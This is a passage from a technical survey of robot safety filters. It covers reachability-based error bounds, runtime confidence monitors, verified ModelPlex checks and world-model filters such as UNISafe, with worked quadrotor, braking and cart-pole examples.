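The second assumption is the limit on how fast the exceedance risk can rise, which depends on how far the state and action have moved since the test and how much the disturbances may have changed. One of Trakas and colleagues' methods for calculating this limit requires a Lipschitz constant for the real machine, which no finite set of measurements can establish. For the simulations, they calculated the limit from the positions of the obstacles, how the program generated displacements, and a cap on how fast the distribution of displacements changed, all of which were known.

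That cap was 0.05 percentage points per step in the corridor runs above. When Trakas and colleagues made the disturbances change ten times as fast, with a test level of 20%, each certificate expired within 20 steps of the start of its test. Even a flawless first test needed at least 13 steps, and later tests needed more because each was allotted a smaller share of the permitted error. The average margin was 1.00 times the starting margin, so the robot gained almost nothing from the tests.

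They then repeated the fast-changing corridor runs with the limit on rising risk reduced or removed:

| Share of the calculated limit applied | Average margin (starting margin = 1) | Runs in which the risk passed 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half | 0.97 | 0 |
| A quarter | 0.83 | 1.5% |
| None | 0.64 | 20% |

Halving the limit caused no visible harm, which suggests that the original limit was conservative. But the theorem no longer covers the lower rows, and Trakas and colleagues could count the failures only because they knew the full distribution of the simulated disturbances. An engineer with a real robot would see the margin shrink but could not measure the risk.

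## Checking the bound while the system runs

An engineer can measure the robot's current model error, though not the chance that the next error will exceed the bound. Fisac and colleagues subtract the acceleration the model predicts for the current command from the acceleration they observe. In the invented quadrotor, full thrust accelerates the vehicle upward at 14.8 m/s² and gravity accelerates it downward at 9.8 m/s², which leaves the net 5 m/s² used so far. At a thrust of 0.7, the model predicts an upward acceleration of about 0.6 m/s². If the vehicle instead accelerates downward at 0.1 m/s², the model error is about 0.7 m/s² downward, which is within the bound of 1 m/s².

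Single acceleration readings are noisy because they are calculated from the difference between successive velocities. In 2014, Akametalu and colleagues controlled their quadrotor's altitude 30 times a second. At that rate, two successive velocity readings that are off by 0.01 m/s in opposite directions change the measured acceleration by 0.6 m/s². Noise alone can trigger a filter. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021), Herbert, Choi and colleagues sometimes saw a simulated quadrotor's permitted region shrink although the disturbance hadn't changed.

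An apparent model error can also come from an error in the estimated position or speed. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* accounts for this by adding the estimation error to the game as another worst-case disturbance. This disturbance grows with the current uncertainty of the estimate, so the filter becomes more cautious when the sensors are less reliable.

### What an error near the edge suggests

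Akametalu and colleagues score each reading by how much of the bound it leaves unused. For a bound that extends a distance *W* on either side of its centre *c*, the score for a measured error *e* is

$$r=1-\frac{|e-c|}{W}$$

The score is 1 at the centre of the bound, 0 at its edge and negative outside. A negative score means the bound is false at this state. A small positive score means the bound holds here, but the model is predicting poorly and the bound may fail at nearby states.

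The filter reacted when the score fell below 0.1. The learned bound extended two standard deviations on each side of the predicted error, so the filter reacted when the actual error was more than 1.8 standard deviations from the prediction. If the Gaussian process is right, this happens at about 7% of states. A flight through five regions with unrelated errors would then have a 31% chance of a false alarm. One alarm is therefore weak evidence against the model, but reacting to it does little harm if the vehicle only has to stay away from the floor for a while.

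A reassuring reading has a limited reach. Fisac and colleagues show that if the error is inside the bound by a margin δ, the bound will keep holding for at least

$$\Delta t=\frac{\delta}{(L_e+L_E)\,C}$$

Here *L*ₑ limits how fast the error can change from state to state, *L*_E limits how fast the bound can change, and *C* is the state's maximum speed. Suppose the quadrotor's bound is the same everywhere and its error depends only on altitude. The reading of 0.7 m/s² leaves a margin of 0.3 m/s². If the error can change by 2 m/s² per metre, the bound is certain to hold for the next 15 centimetres, but a quadrotor descending at 2 m/s needs 50 centimetres to stop. If it can change by only 0.5 m/s² per metre, the bound is certain to hold for 60 centimetres, which is enough.

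### One correct boundary is enough

The filter doesn't need the bound to hold throughout the safe set. This follows from the equation for the safety value *V*. Once the value has stopped changing with the time horizon, *V*ₜ is zero. Neither entry inside the braces can then be negative, so at every state in the safe set

$$\max_{a\in A}\;\min_{e\in E(x)}\;\nabla V\cdot f(x,a,e)\;\ge\;0$$

The safe action keeps the value from falling for every error in the bound *E*(*x*). If the true error at *x* is within that bound, the safe action also keeps the real system's value from falling there.

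For any α ≥ 0, the states where the value is exactly α form the boundary of an inner region where the value is at least α. Suppose the bound contains the true error at every state on this boundary. The safe action then keeps the value from falling there, and the system cannot leave the region without crossing the boundary. The system therefore stays inside as long as the filter applies the safe action on the boundary, however large the errors are elsewhere.

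In the invented quadrotor, suppose the true error is 1 m/s² downward above 0.3 metres and 2.5 m/s² downward below that, so the bound of 1 m/s² is false near the floor. A standard filter lets the vehicle descend at 2 m/s until it is 0.5 metres above the floor and then applies full thrust. The vehicle is still descending at about 1.5 m/s when it reaches 0.3 metres, and it hits the floor at about 0.9 m/s.

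Every state with a value of 0.3 is at an altitude of 0.3 metres or more, so the bound is correct along that boundary. A filter that used this boundary would apply full thrust at 0.8 metres, and the vehicle would stop 0.3 metres above the floor. The same false bound and value function would then be enough to keep the vehicle safe.

The safe set contains infinitely many such boundaries, and only one has to be correct. But the theorem doesn't identify the correct one, and there may be none. Fisac and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore gives no rule for when the filter should intervene.

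### Retreating inward

The filter that Akametalu and colleagues flew in 2014 starts with the edge of the safe set, where the value is zero, as its boundary. Whenever a reading's score falls to the threshold, the filter moves the boundary inward to the vehicle's current value, unless the boundary is already further in. It then applies the safe action at the new boundary, which does not move back out until the system has learned a new bound.

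For example, the invented quadrotor descending at 1 m/s at an altitude of 0.7 metres has a value of 0.575. If it measures an error of 0.95 m/s² there, the score is 0.05 and the filter moves the boundary to 0.575. If the quadrotor later descended at 2 m/s, it would have to start braking at about 1.08 metres instead of 0.5.

Akametalu and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the system safe if the bound still holds where the alarm goes off and at least one correct boundary lies between there and the edge of the safe set. A higher threshold triggers the retreat earlier, when more boundaries remain between the vehicle and the edge, but also causes more unnecessary retreats. The retreat can work even when the proof's conditions fail, as it did in their test with a bound ten times too small.

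### Local and global confidence

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues replaced the score with probabilities. Each new reading updates the Gaussian process, while the bound stays as it was when the system last computed the safe set. The local confidence is the updated probability that the old bound contains the error at the vehicle's current state. For a bound from *e*₋ to *e*₊ and an updated estimate *m* with standard deviation *s*, it is

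$$\lambda=\Phi\!\left(\frac{e_+-m}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{e_--m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the engineer sets the bound at 95%, the local confidence starts at 95% everywhere. The table shows what happens to it when new readings move the estimate.

| Shift of the estimate, in old standard deviations | Confidence if the standard deviation is unchanged | Confidence if it has halved |
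|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 83% | 97% |
| 2 | 48% | 47% |
| 3 | 15% | 2% |

The filter applies the safe action whenever the local confidence falls below a threshold, and returns control when the confidence recovers. In their flights, Fisac and colleagues left the standard deviation unchanged to save effort. They describe this as conservative, which it is while the estimate lies inside the bound. In the last two rows the estimate is outside it, and the shortcut slightly overstates the confidence. A filter with any threshold above one half would still intervene in those cases.

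The safe action keeps the value from falling at the current state with a probability at least equal to the local confidence. This guarantee doesn't cover the states the vehicle will pass through next.

The global confidence covers them by using the level-set result. It is the probability, given all the data, that at least one correct boundary lies between the vehicle and the edge of the safe set:

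$$\gamma(x)=P\big(\text{for some }\alpha\in[0,V(x)],\;\; e(y)\in E(y)\ \text{ wherever } V(y)=\alpha\big)$$

If the filter takes over when this probability falls to 90%, for example, the safe action has at least a 90% chance of keeping the system safe from then on. Moving inward tends to raise the global confidence because it puts more boundaries between the vehicle and the edge.

The local measure takes two evaluations of the bell curve, so a small computer can update it at every control step. The global measure involves every point on infinitely many boundaries, so Fisac and colleagues approximate it by sampling. The numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points at once, such as five points on each of five boundaries. They suggest computing the probability for each boundary separately and keeping the highest, which allows about 25 points per boundary. Even this method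 was too slow for many mobile robots. Sampling can also overstate the confidence in a boundary, since the bound may fail between the sampled points.

The global measure is also harder to satisfy. If a boundary passes through five regions with independent errors, and the bound holds in each with 95% probability, it holds along the whole boundary with only 77% probability. If every boundary were like this, a filter that kept only the best one and required 90% probability would never let the learner take control. To meet that requirement, the engineer would have to start with a bound that holds with about 98% probability at each state, which shrinks the safe set.

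Both measures come from the same Gaussian process as the bound. If its kernel is set for errors that change more slowly than the real ones, a good reading raises the confidence over too wide an area. Fisac and colleagues re-estimate the kernel's parameters only when they compute a new bound, because doing so after every reading would take too long.

### A bound relearned in flight

Fisac and colleagues tested the local measure in two experiments. In the first, a quadrotor flew with the same two target altitudes and initial bound as in the flight with the untrained learner. The readings were consistent with that bound. After 10 seconds the system fitted a Gaussian process to the data and computed a new safe set, which took about 2 seconds. The quadrotor switched to the new set without landing.

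The new set was too large because ten seconds of data had produced an inaccurate bound. Soon after the switch, the measured errors repeatedly came close to the bound. Each time, the filter overrode the learner, and the vehicle climbed instead of following the reference down to the lower altitude.

The system then computed another bound from the first 20 seconds of flight. The resulting safe set was larger than the original one and smaller than the faulty one. With this set, the vehicle resumed its descents, and low confidence no longer triggered the filter. Fisac and colleagues later found that the vehicle had stayed inside the last safe set the system computed for the whole flight, even before the system had computed it.

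The experiment is good evidence that a system can recover from a bad update without starting from a bound that is always too wide. It is weaker evidence that the check prevented a crash, because no comparison flight used the faulty set with the check switched off, and the final set came from data from the same flight.

### The fan

In the second experiment, with the floor fan, Fisac and colleagues did compare flights with and without the check, on the same slow up-and-down path. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly in the flight without the check.

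With the check, the filter detected the mismatch as the vehicle approached the floor and imposed the safe action. The vehicle stayed out of the disturbed region for the rest of the flight. When the reference led it down a second time, the filter turned it back again. Fisac and colleagues had switched off the learning of new bounds, so only the check and the original value function protected the vehicle.

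They used only local confidence, which doesn't guarantee safety over a whole flight, but the conditions suited it well. The fan's effect grew towards the floor, so the vehicle experienced a mild disturbance before a dangerous one. The reference was slow, and the safe action still provided enough thrust to move the vehicle away.

### Monitors derived from a proof

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a similar check for systems whose safety has been proved with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. It tests whether the verified model could have produced the change between two successive readings. If it could, the safety proof applies to what the system has just done; otherwise, the system switches to a fallback action.

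Their running example is a water tank that must not overflow. The controller chooses a net inflow *f* and gets another turn within ε seconds. If *x* is the level at one reading, *x*⁺ the level after a further *t* seconds and *m* the maximum, the monitor requires

$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\varepsilon},\qquad x^+=x+f\,t,\qquad x\ge0,\quad x^+\ge0,\quad 0\le t\le\varepsilon$$

The first condition checks the controller's choice, and the second checks the physics. The prover derives both conditions from the model and proves them correct, which matters because a check written by hand can be wrong too. Mitsch and Platzer show that someone could easily misread the timer in this small model and write a condition that the system would normally violate.

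Simpler checks would come too late. An alarm that sounds only once the tank overflows is useless. Mitsch and Platzer explain that it is also too late to sound the alarm once the invariant (the property the controller is proved to preserve) is false, because the controller is then no longer guaranteed to be safe.

A model monitor can detect an error too late to prevent harm. Suppose the tank holds 10 litres, the level is 9.5 and the controller acts once a second. The rule permits an inflow of 0.5 litres per second. If a faulty valve delivers 0.7, the next reading is 10.2 litres instead of the 10 that the model predicts. The monitor correctly reports the mismatch, but only after the tank has overflowed.

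For this reason, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which checks before each action whether the system would remain safe if reality differed from the model by up to a fixed amount. If the flow may exceed the command by up to 0.2 litres per second, the controller may command at most 0.3 litres per second, and the tank stays within its limit. Someone still has to choose the 0.2 bound. Mitsch and Platzer say that without a bound on the deviation, no method can guarantee safety between readings, and their monitors can then only start efforts to limit the damage as early as possible.

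The model monitor also needs such limits, because no real sensor will show exactly *x* + *ft*. Mitsch and Platzer therefore build sensor error and flow disturbance into the model. The monitor then checks whether some constant disturbance within the limits would explain the new reading. A flow that is far too high for half a second and far too low for the next could pass this test, since the monitor checks only the total flow.

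*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) applies the method to robots that drive among obstacles, and *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends it to systems whose sensors don't reveal every variable. The check on the controller doesn't depend on how the controller makes its choices. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies this check to a neural network that drives a car. For a simplified car whose position must stay positive, the network may choose any velocity that would keep the position positive until the next decision.

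### Learning which model is true

A monitor that finds a mismatch shows that the model is wrong but doesn't supply a better one. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, start with several models, each with its own verified controller. The learner may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining model. After each step, the algorithm discards the models whose predictions don't match what happened, so the learner has more actions to choose from as the list gets shorter.

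Engineers prepare the list of models in advance by altering a verified model and its proof together. One alteration adds a noise term to the equations and tightens the controller to account for the noise. Another replaces a stationary obstacle with one that moves in a circle and requires the robot to keep clear of the whole circle.

Suppose the engineer of the braking vehicle lists three possible shortfalls, 1, 2 and 3 m/s². To be safe under all three, the vehicle can travel at no more than 7.1 m/s when it is 12.5 metres from the wall. One full stop with a measured deceleration of 3 m/s² rules out shortfalls of 1 and 3 m/s², which raises the limit to 8.66 m/s. Fulton and Platzer's active version of the algorithm favours actions like this, which distinguish between the remaining models. They prove that it eventually identifies the accurate model if, in every state and for each wrong model,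 some action is safe under all the models and shows that model to be wrong.

The safety theorem assumes that the accurate model is on the list from the beginning. If the true shortfall is 4 m/s², a vehicle travelling at 7.1 m/s brakes at the permitted point and hits the wall at 5 m/s. The first braking measurement rules out all three models, leaving the list empty. The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so it allows every action when the list is empty. The theorem's assumption excludes this case, but a real implementation would need a fallback for it.

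Fulton and Platzer simulated a car following another while an unknown factor multiplies its relative acceleration. Over 1,000 training episodes, with a new factor in each, their method had no safety violations. Their earlier method, which used a single model, had 204 more crashes. The list of models contained the correct one by design, so the simulation shows the benefit of narrowing down a good list but not how often engineers can write one.

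### Faster safe sets

A retreat gives the system time to compute a new safe set. This took seconds for the quadrotor model with two state variables, but takes far longer for larger models. Herbert and colleagues reduced the computing time for a quadrotor model with ten. They split the model into two parts with four variables each and one with two, which for this vehicle gives the same answer as the full calculation. They also started each calculation from the previous safe set and solved it on a coarse grid before refining it. With the split alone, an update took about 3 hours. Starting from the previous safe set reduced this to 22 minutes, and adding the coarse grid reduced it to 2 minutes.

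In a full simulation, with the flight software running at the same time, updates took 3.3 minutes on average. That is a large improvement, but the vehicle still has to stay safe during those minutes while operating inside a region computed from a false bound.

For the two-variable quadrotor, the new method cut the update time after a change of wind from 2.4 seconds to 0.7. The retreat was hardly shorter, because the vehicle spent most of it collecting data and fitting the Gaussian process. The simulated wind was blowing upward, which would have helped the vehicle stay in the air, but it pushed the error outside the bound. Comparing the error with the bound doesn't distinguish helpful errors from harmful ones, so the filter kept the vehicle away from the floor until it had the new safe set.

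*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) describes a solver that runs on a graphics processor and recomputes reachable sets fast enough for robot control. With it, a car could update its safe set as road friction changes. The paper leaves the most relevant experiment for future work. That experiment would compare recomputed, precomputed and neural safe sets on the same robot while the disturbance changes during a mission.

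Another approach is to do the heavy computation beforehand for many conditions. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one value function for a car with eight state variables. The function takes the shape of the track boundary, the friction and the size of the disturbance as inputs. They ran it on a full-scale vehicle near its handling limit, and lap times differed by 3.1% across three versions of the function, so the filter slows the car only a little. The car still needs a source for the friction value, and the lap times don't show what happens if that value is wrong.

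Shih, Meier and Rai's *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics* replaces a stored safe set with a simulation run at each step. They first train a safety policy in simulation for a range of masses and other physical constants. At each step, the robot simulates this policy from its current state, using its latest estimates of the constants. If the simulated path keeps enough clearance, the robot may take any action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The robot then uses each real movement to improve its estimates. In simulated tests, a quadrotor with eight state variables and a three-link arm avoided obstacles more reliably with this method than with a safe set computed for fixed constants. The method adapts quickly to a heavier load because mass is one of its constants, but it can't adapt in the same way to an effect that none of its constants describes, such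 as the rotor lag in the earlier example.

### When the warning comes too late

A faster solver doesn't help if the first sign of trouble appears when recovery is already impossible. Suppose the error in the invented quadrotor jumps to 2.5 m/s² downward at 0.8 metres above the floor, and the filter needs 0.2 seconds to notice. If the vehicle is descending at a steady 1 m/s, it drops 20 centimetres before the filter reacts and another 20 while braking, so it stops 40 centimetres above the floor. At 2 m/s, it drops 40 centimetres before the filter reacts and needs another 80 to stop, so it hits the floor at about 1.4 m/s. Both speeds were allowed at that altitude, so an engineer who relies on this check should also limit the speed at which the vehicle enters unfamiliar states.

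Sometimes the system can get the warning earlier by running a short test. The fault in the braking vehicle shows only under hard braking, which normally begins too late. If the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes fully for 0.2 seconds when it is 20 metres from the wall, it can measure its actual deceleration of 3 m/s² with 18 metres left. It has then slowed to 9.4 m/s and needs fewer than 15 metres to stop. The test has the same purpose as Fulton and Platzer's choice of revealing actions, but it makes the ride slightly longer and less comfortable.

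An early warning is useful only if the backup action still works. The retreats in the flight experiments succeeded because full thrust could overcome the disturbance. If the downward error in the hypothetical quadrotor exceeded 5 m/s², the vehicle would fall even if the filter detected the error at once. The filter also uses the old value function to choose where to retreat. For a quadrotor between floor and ceiling, the value is highest near the middle of the room. If the unmodelled force is strongest there, the backup action moves the vehicle into it.

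The hardest condition to meet is that errors measured so far must be informative about errors ahead. In the earlier example, the last two metres of road before the wall are icy, and the brakes lose 3 m/s² there instead of 1. The engineer doesn't know about the ice and sets the bound just above 1 m/s². The vehicle starts braking from 10 m/s at 12.5 metres from the wall, and for more than ten metres every measured error stays within the bound. The uncertainty of a Gaussian process with a long length scale would shrink along the way. The vehicle reaches the ice at about 4 m/s and hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s.

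If the filter had required the vehicle to stop two metres short of the wall, its whole boundary would have been on dry road, where the bound held, and the level-set result would have guaranteed a safe stop. But no measurement on the dry road showed that this boundary was needed.

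## Safety filters built on learned world models

An engineer can compare a quadrotor's measured acceleration with the predicted one because acceleration is a variable in her model. For many household tasks, nobody knows which variables to include. When a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets, a spill may depend on how the bag folds, how full it is and where the gripper holds it. A camera can show that the sweets have spilled, but equations that predict the spill are very hard to write. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) therefore carries out the safety analysis inside a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions, in this case from camera images. Later papers call the resulting filter LatentSafe.

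### Training a filter on imagined trajectories

The filter has four learned parts. An encoder compresses each image into a latent, a list of numbers that represents the state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. A failure classifier, trained on images labelled safe or unsafe, gives each latent a score that is negative if the image shows a failure. A neural network learns the safety value by reinforcement learning on trajectories that the dynamics model generates. Researchers call these trajectories imagined, because the real robot doesn't move.

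In one experiment the latent state had 544 dimensions, far more than the half-dozen a grid can handle. Each imagined trajectory started from a real image in the training data and ran for only 25 steps, to keep it close to those data.

If *c*(*z*) is the classifier's score for the latent *z*, and *z*′ is the next latent that the model predicts for action *a*, the value satisfies

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,c(z)+\gamma\min\Big\{c(z),\;\max_{a}\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big]\Big\}$$

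The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes the learning converge. As γ approaches 1, the value becomes the smaller of the present score and the best value one step later, as in the grid calculation for the quadrotor. But the grid calculation also took a minimum over every error within the bound, whereas this equation only averages over the model's own predictions. The filter therefore assumes that the model error is zero, apart from any randomness the model has learned.

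In a simulated task where a robot arm had to work among objects without toppling them, the filter reduced failures by 63.6% compared with the unfiltered controller. On a real arm, it corrected a human operator's movements that would have spilled a bag of sweets. But Nakamura and colleagues say that even a perfect solution of the equation would assure safety only relative to the training data. The robot would avoid failure as well as possible "in its representation of the world".

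### How one optimistic prediction spreads

Suppose a robot is in a state where all five possible actions lead to failure, with a value of −1. The world model predicts four outcomes correctly but predicts that the fifth action leads to a safe state with a value of 0.5. The equation takes the maximum over actions, so with γ close to 1 the state gets a value of about 0.5 instead of −1. The backup policy picks the fifth action for the same reason. Any earlier state from which the robot can reach this one may also get a positive value, and the filter will intervene too late or not at all.

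A pessimistic mistake about one of the five actions would not have changed the result, because the calculation uses only the highest value. It therefore tends to select the model's optimistic errors, as the planner did when it chose the best of 100 predicted results.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model trained on images of a simulated car that drives at a fixed speed and can only steer. For one of the two forbidden regions, the training data never showed the car inside. When the model predicted what would happen as the car drove into that region, the imagined car jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A value function learned from such trajectories will treat driving into the region as a way to reach safety.

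### Counting unfamiliar states as unsafe

Seo and colleagues' remedy, UNISafe, treats the unfamiliar as a failure in its own right. They train several networks to predict the next latent from the same latent and action. They then measure how much the predictions differ beyond the randomness that each network predicts. If this disagreement is *u* and the permitted limit is ε, the score in the value equation becomes

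$$\tilde c=\min\{\,c(z),\;\kappa\,(\varepsilon-u)\,\}$$

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The score is negative if the image shows a failure or the networks disagree too much, so the safety value steers the robot away from both.

The check has to examine the step from one latent to the next, because the misplaced car's latent looks ordinary. In a test where the training data contained no forbidden states, UNISafe recognized 95% of the unsafe states, while a method that checked only whether each latent looked familiar recognized 56%.

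Choosing ε involves the same tradeoff as choosing an error bound. At the calibrated limit, UNISafe accepted 93% of the safe states in this test. When Seo and colleagues raised the limit by 0.3, it accepted 98% of the safe states but recognized only 43% of the unsafe ones. When they lowered it by 0.3, UNISafe accepted 85% of the safe states and recognized 96% of the unsafe ones.

The limit was set by conformal prediction on held-out familiar trajectories because no labelled examples of unfamiliar ones were available. The resulting guarantee bounds how often the filter raises a false alarm in familiar conditions, but not how many hazards it misses. The world model can still make a wrong prediction on a familiar step.

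They also simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting conditions:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, without separating randomness from unfamiliarity | 54% | 18% | 28% |

UNISafe intervened about five times as often as LatentSafe, yet the arm succeeded slightly more often. If the randomness is not subtracted (last row), the filter avoids unpredictable but harmless movements, and the arm often runs out of time. Seo and colleagues also used a real arm to replay 50 recorded Jenga attempts in which the tower had collapsed. Fewer replays ended in a collapse with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

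### Imagined trajectories that drift back to familiar ground

UNISafe relies on the networks disagreeing where the model is wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for the type of world model used in the car experiments. They trained models on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged robot run, and chose starting states where the disagreement was either very low or very high. From each state, the model predicted 50 steps. They then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted positions of the robot's body with the simulated ones.

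The imagined positions moved further and further from the simulated ones. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement between the networks was high at first but soon fell to the level seen from familiar ones, even as the error kept growing. The imagined trajectories appeared to drift towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data, where the networks agree. A comparison model that predicts physical variables such as joint angles directly gave unstable predictions and high disagreement from an unfamiliar start, which at least made the problem visible.

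The models also overestimated reward, probably because much of the data in the well-covered region came from successful behaviour. If most of a robot's training data are safe, the model's imagined trajectories could drift towards safe states in the same way, though Berger and colleagues did not test safety filters. Their evidence for the drift is mostly visual and comes from two-dimensional projections of the latents.

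UNISafe is partly protected against this because a single alarm anywhere along an imagined trajectory lowers the safety value. The disagreement was high on the first unfamiliar steps, when the alarm would be needed. The protection fails if the model is wrong about a step that looks familiar from the start.

### A car that moves faster than predicted

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model on 1,500 trajectories of a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.

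The higher speed widens the car's turning circle. Nakamura and colleagues used a speed of 1 m/s and a steering limit of 1.25 radians per second for a similar car, which gives a minimum turning radius of 0.8 metres. At 1.5 m/s and the same steering limit, the radius is 1.2 metres. A value function trained at the lower speed therefore classifies as safe some positions from which the faster car can't turn away in time.

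UNISafe gave no alarm before the collision. Its networks had all learned from data at the old speed, and their predictions of where the car would go next were wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Because the predictions agreed, a map of the networks' disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the slippery region and the rest of the floor.

Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, the method from *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*. After each step, ACoFi compares the filter's value for the chosen action with a value recalculated from the new latent. If the recalculated value is lower, the filter becomes more cautious. In the slippery region, the recalculated value was not lower for several steps, so the filter did not become more cautious and the car hit the obstacle. Both values came from networks trained on the same imagined trajectories,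 and at each new position they were for a car that could still turn in the tighter circle. The comparison tests whether the value function is consistent with itself, and it can be consistent even when the dynamics are wrong.

Cao and Bansal's method measures the distance between the latent the model predicted and the latent the encoder infers from the next image. If the car moved 5 centimetres per step in training, the next image now shows it 2.5 centimetres beyond the predicted position. The measured error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the region.

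The filter then considers every latent within a distance *q* of the next prediction ẑ and uses the lowest value it can find:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

Adaptive conformal inference sets *q* from the errors observed so far and caps it at a fixed maximum. As *q* grew in the slippery region, the lowest value dropped, and the backup policy took over early enough to steer around the obstacle.

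This restores the minimum over errors that the original latent equation lacks, but only for the next step. *V* is still based on the old speed at every later step, and the backup policy was trained in the wrong model. It worked here because turning earlier made up for the wider turning circle. If the true dynamics had required a different manoeuvre, starting the old one sooner might not have helped.

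### A vase and a tomato

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model had learned from 3,000 trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. With only the model's ordinary errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and about the same success rate as the others. Cao and Bansal then increased the mismatch by doubling or halving the model's time step, or by delaying the camera images by up to four steps. Under these conditions, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe or ACoFi.

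UNISafe had the fewest failures in these harder tests, but it often left the task unfinished. It kept classifying the arm's state as unfamiliar and calling the backup policy until the arm stalled. The disagreement between its networks, which had stayed low for the slippery car, was above its limit much of the time. Cao and Bansal suggest that the networks disagree more on this task because it involves more complicated images, actions and contacts.

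The paper's own method also left more tasks unfinished as the mismatch grew. The paper explains that the filter can move the arm back to a safe position, but the ordinary controller had never learned to resume from there. It adds that an unfinished task can be continued later, whereas a toppled vase can't be undone, which is a good argument for an arm on a table because waiting is harmless there.

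Cao and Bansal also tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They recorded 20 successful and 20 failed attempts in each of three conditions and replayed them under four filters, for 480 runs. In ordinary conditions, every filter rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi rescued few, while UNISafe and the new method still rescued many. When the images were ten steps old (about two thirds of a second), the new method rescued twice as many attempts as the best of the other filters. Because the arm followed recorded commands, these runs couldn't show the stalling seen in the simulation.

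The results are good evidence that measured prediction error can reveal mistakes that network disagreement misses. They are not a safety proof, and Cao and Bansal say that the method "is reactive and does not provide formal safety guarantees". Their theorem concerns only how often the prediction error exceeds *q*. With the settings for the tomato task and a run of *T* steps, it limits the share of such steps to

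$$0.2+0.25+\frac{17}{T}$$

in at least 75% of runs. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, the limit is 56%. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, and the filter's own interventions can make this false.

### An exact model that misses the danger

Prediction error can reveal a problem only if the encoder keeps the affected variable. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) gives an example in which the prediction error is zero. A cart balances a pole on a track that ends 2 metres either side of the centre, and the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation, not the cart's position. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on these two variables and the force on the cart, so a model of the latent can be perfect.

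Two simulated runs had identical pole motion. One cart started at rest in the centre, and the other started 1.5 metres out, moving outward at 0.5 m/s. The latents, commands and prediction errors were the same throughout. One cart ran off the track after 1.8 seconds, and the other ran off the opposite end after 9.0 seconds. A monitor that receives only the latents and commands cannot distinguish the two runs, because its input is the same in both.

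Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models* that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable that determines which action is safe. Training does not specifically favor encoders that keep such a variable.

Mootz and colleagues show that a barrier function on the latent needs a margin with two parts:

$$\frac{L\,b}{k}+D$$

Here *b* is the bound on the latent model's error, *L* is the limit on how steeply the barrier function changes, and *k* is the rate constant in the barrier condition. *D* is the largest amount by which true safety can fall below a reference value among reachable states with the same latent. A better model reduces *b* but does not change *D*. For the encoder that drops the cart's position, *D* is infinite, so no margin is large enough.

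They estimated both parts for learned encoders of the cart and pole. Thirty encoders were trained only to predict the latent dynamics and imitate a controller. Another thirty were also trained so that a simple formula could recover the cart's position from the latent. The average model error was no smaller in the second group (1.29 against 0.96), but the median estimate of *D* was much lower (0.03 against 0.80), on a scale where safety is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at its ends.

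Mootz and colleagues then raised *k* from 1 to 8, which cuts the part of the margin that covers model error to an eighth. The estimated margin left a usable region for 3 of the 30 encoders trained to keep the position when *k* was 1, and for all 30 when it was 8. It left none for the 29 other encoders in the comparison at either value. These are estimates from samples of a very simple system, but they separate two sources of conservatism. When a filter refuses safe states because it allows for errors in the dynamics, better predictions or a justified narrower bound can let it accept them. When a safe state and an unsafe one share a latent, changing the bound can only switch the filter between accepting both and refusing both.

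### The smallest possible refusal rate

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, propose using recorded data to measure the loss of information. They label each recorded action as safe or unsafe by its outcome, and group actions with similar latents and commands into cells. Their measure, the overlap, is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

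Suppose an engineer has recorded 100 safe actions and 10 unsafe ones, which fall into three cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 8 |

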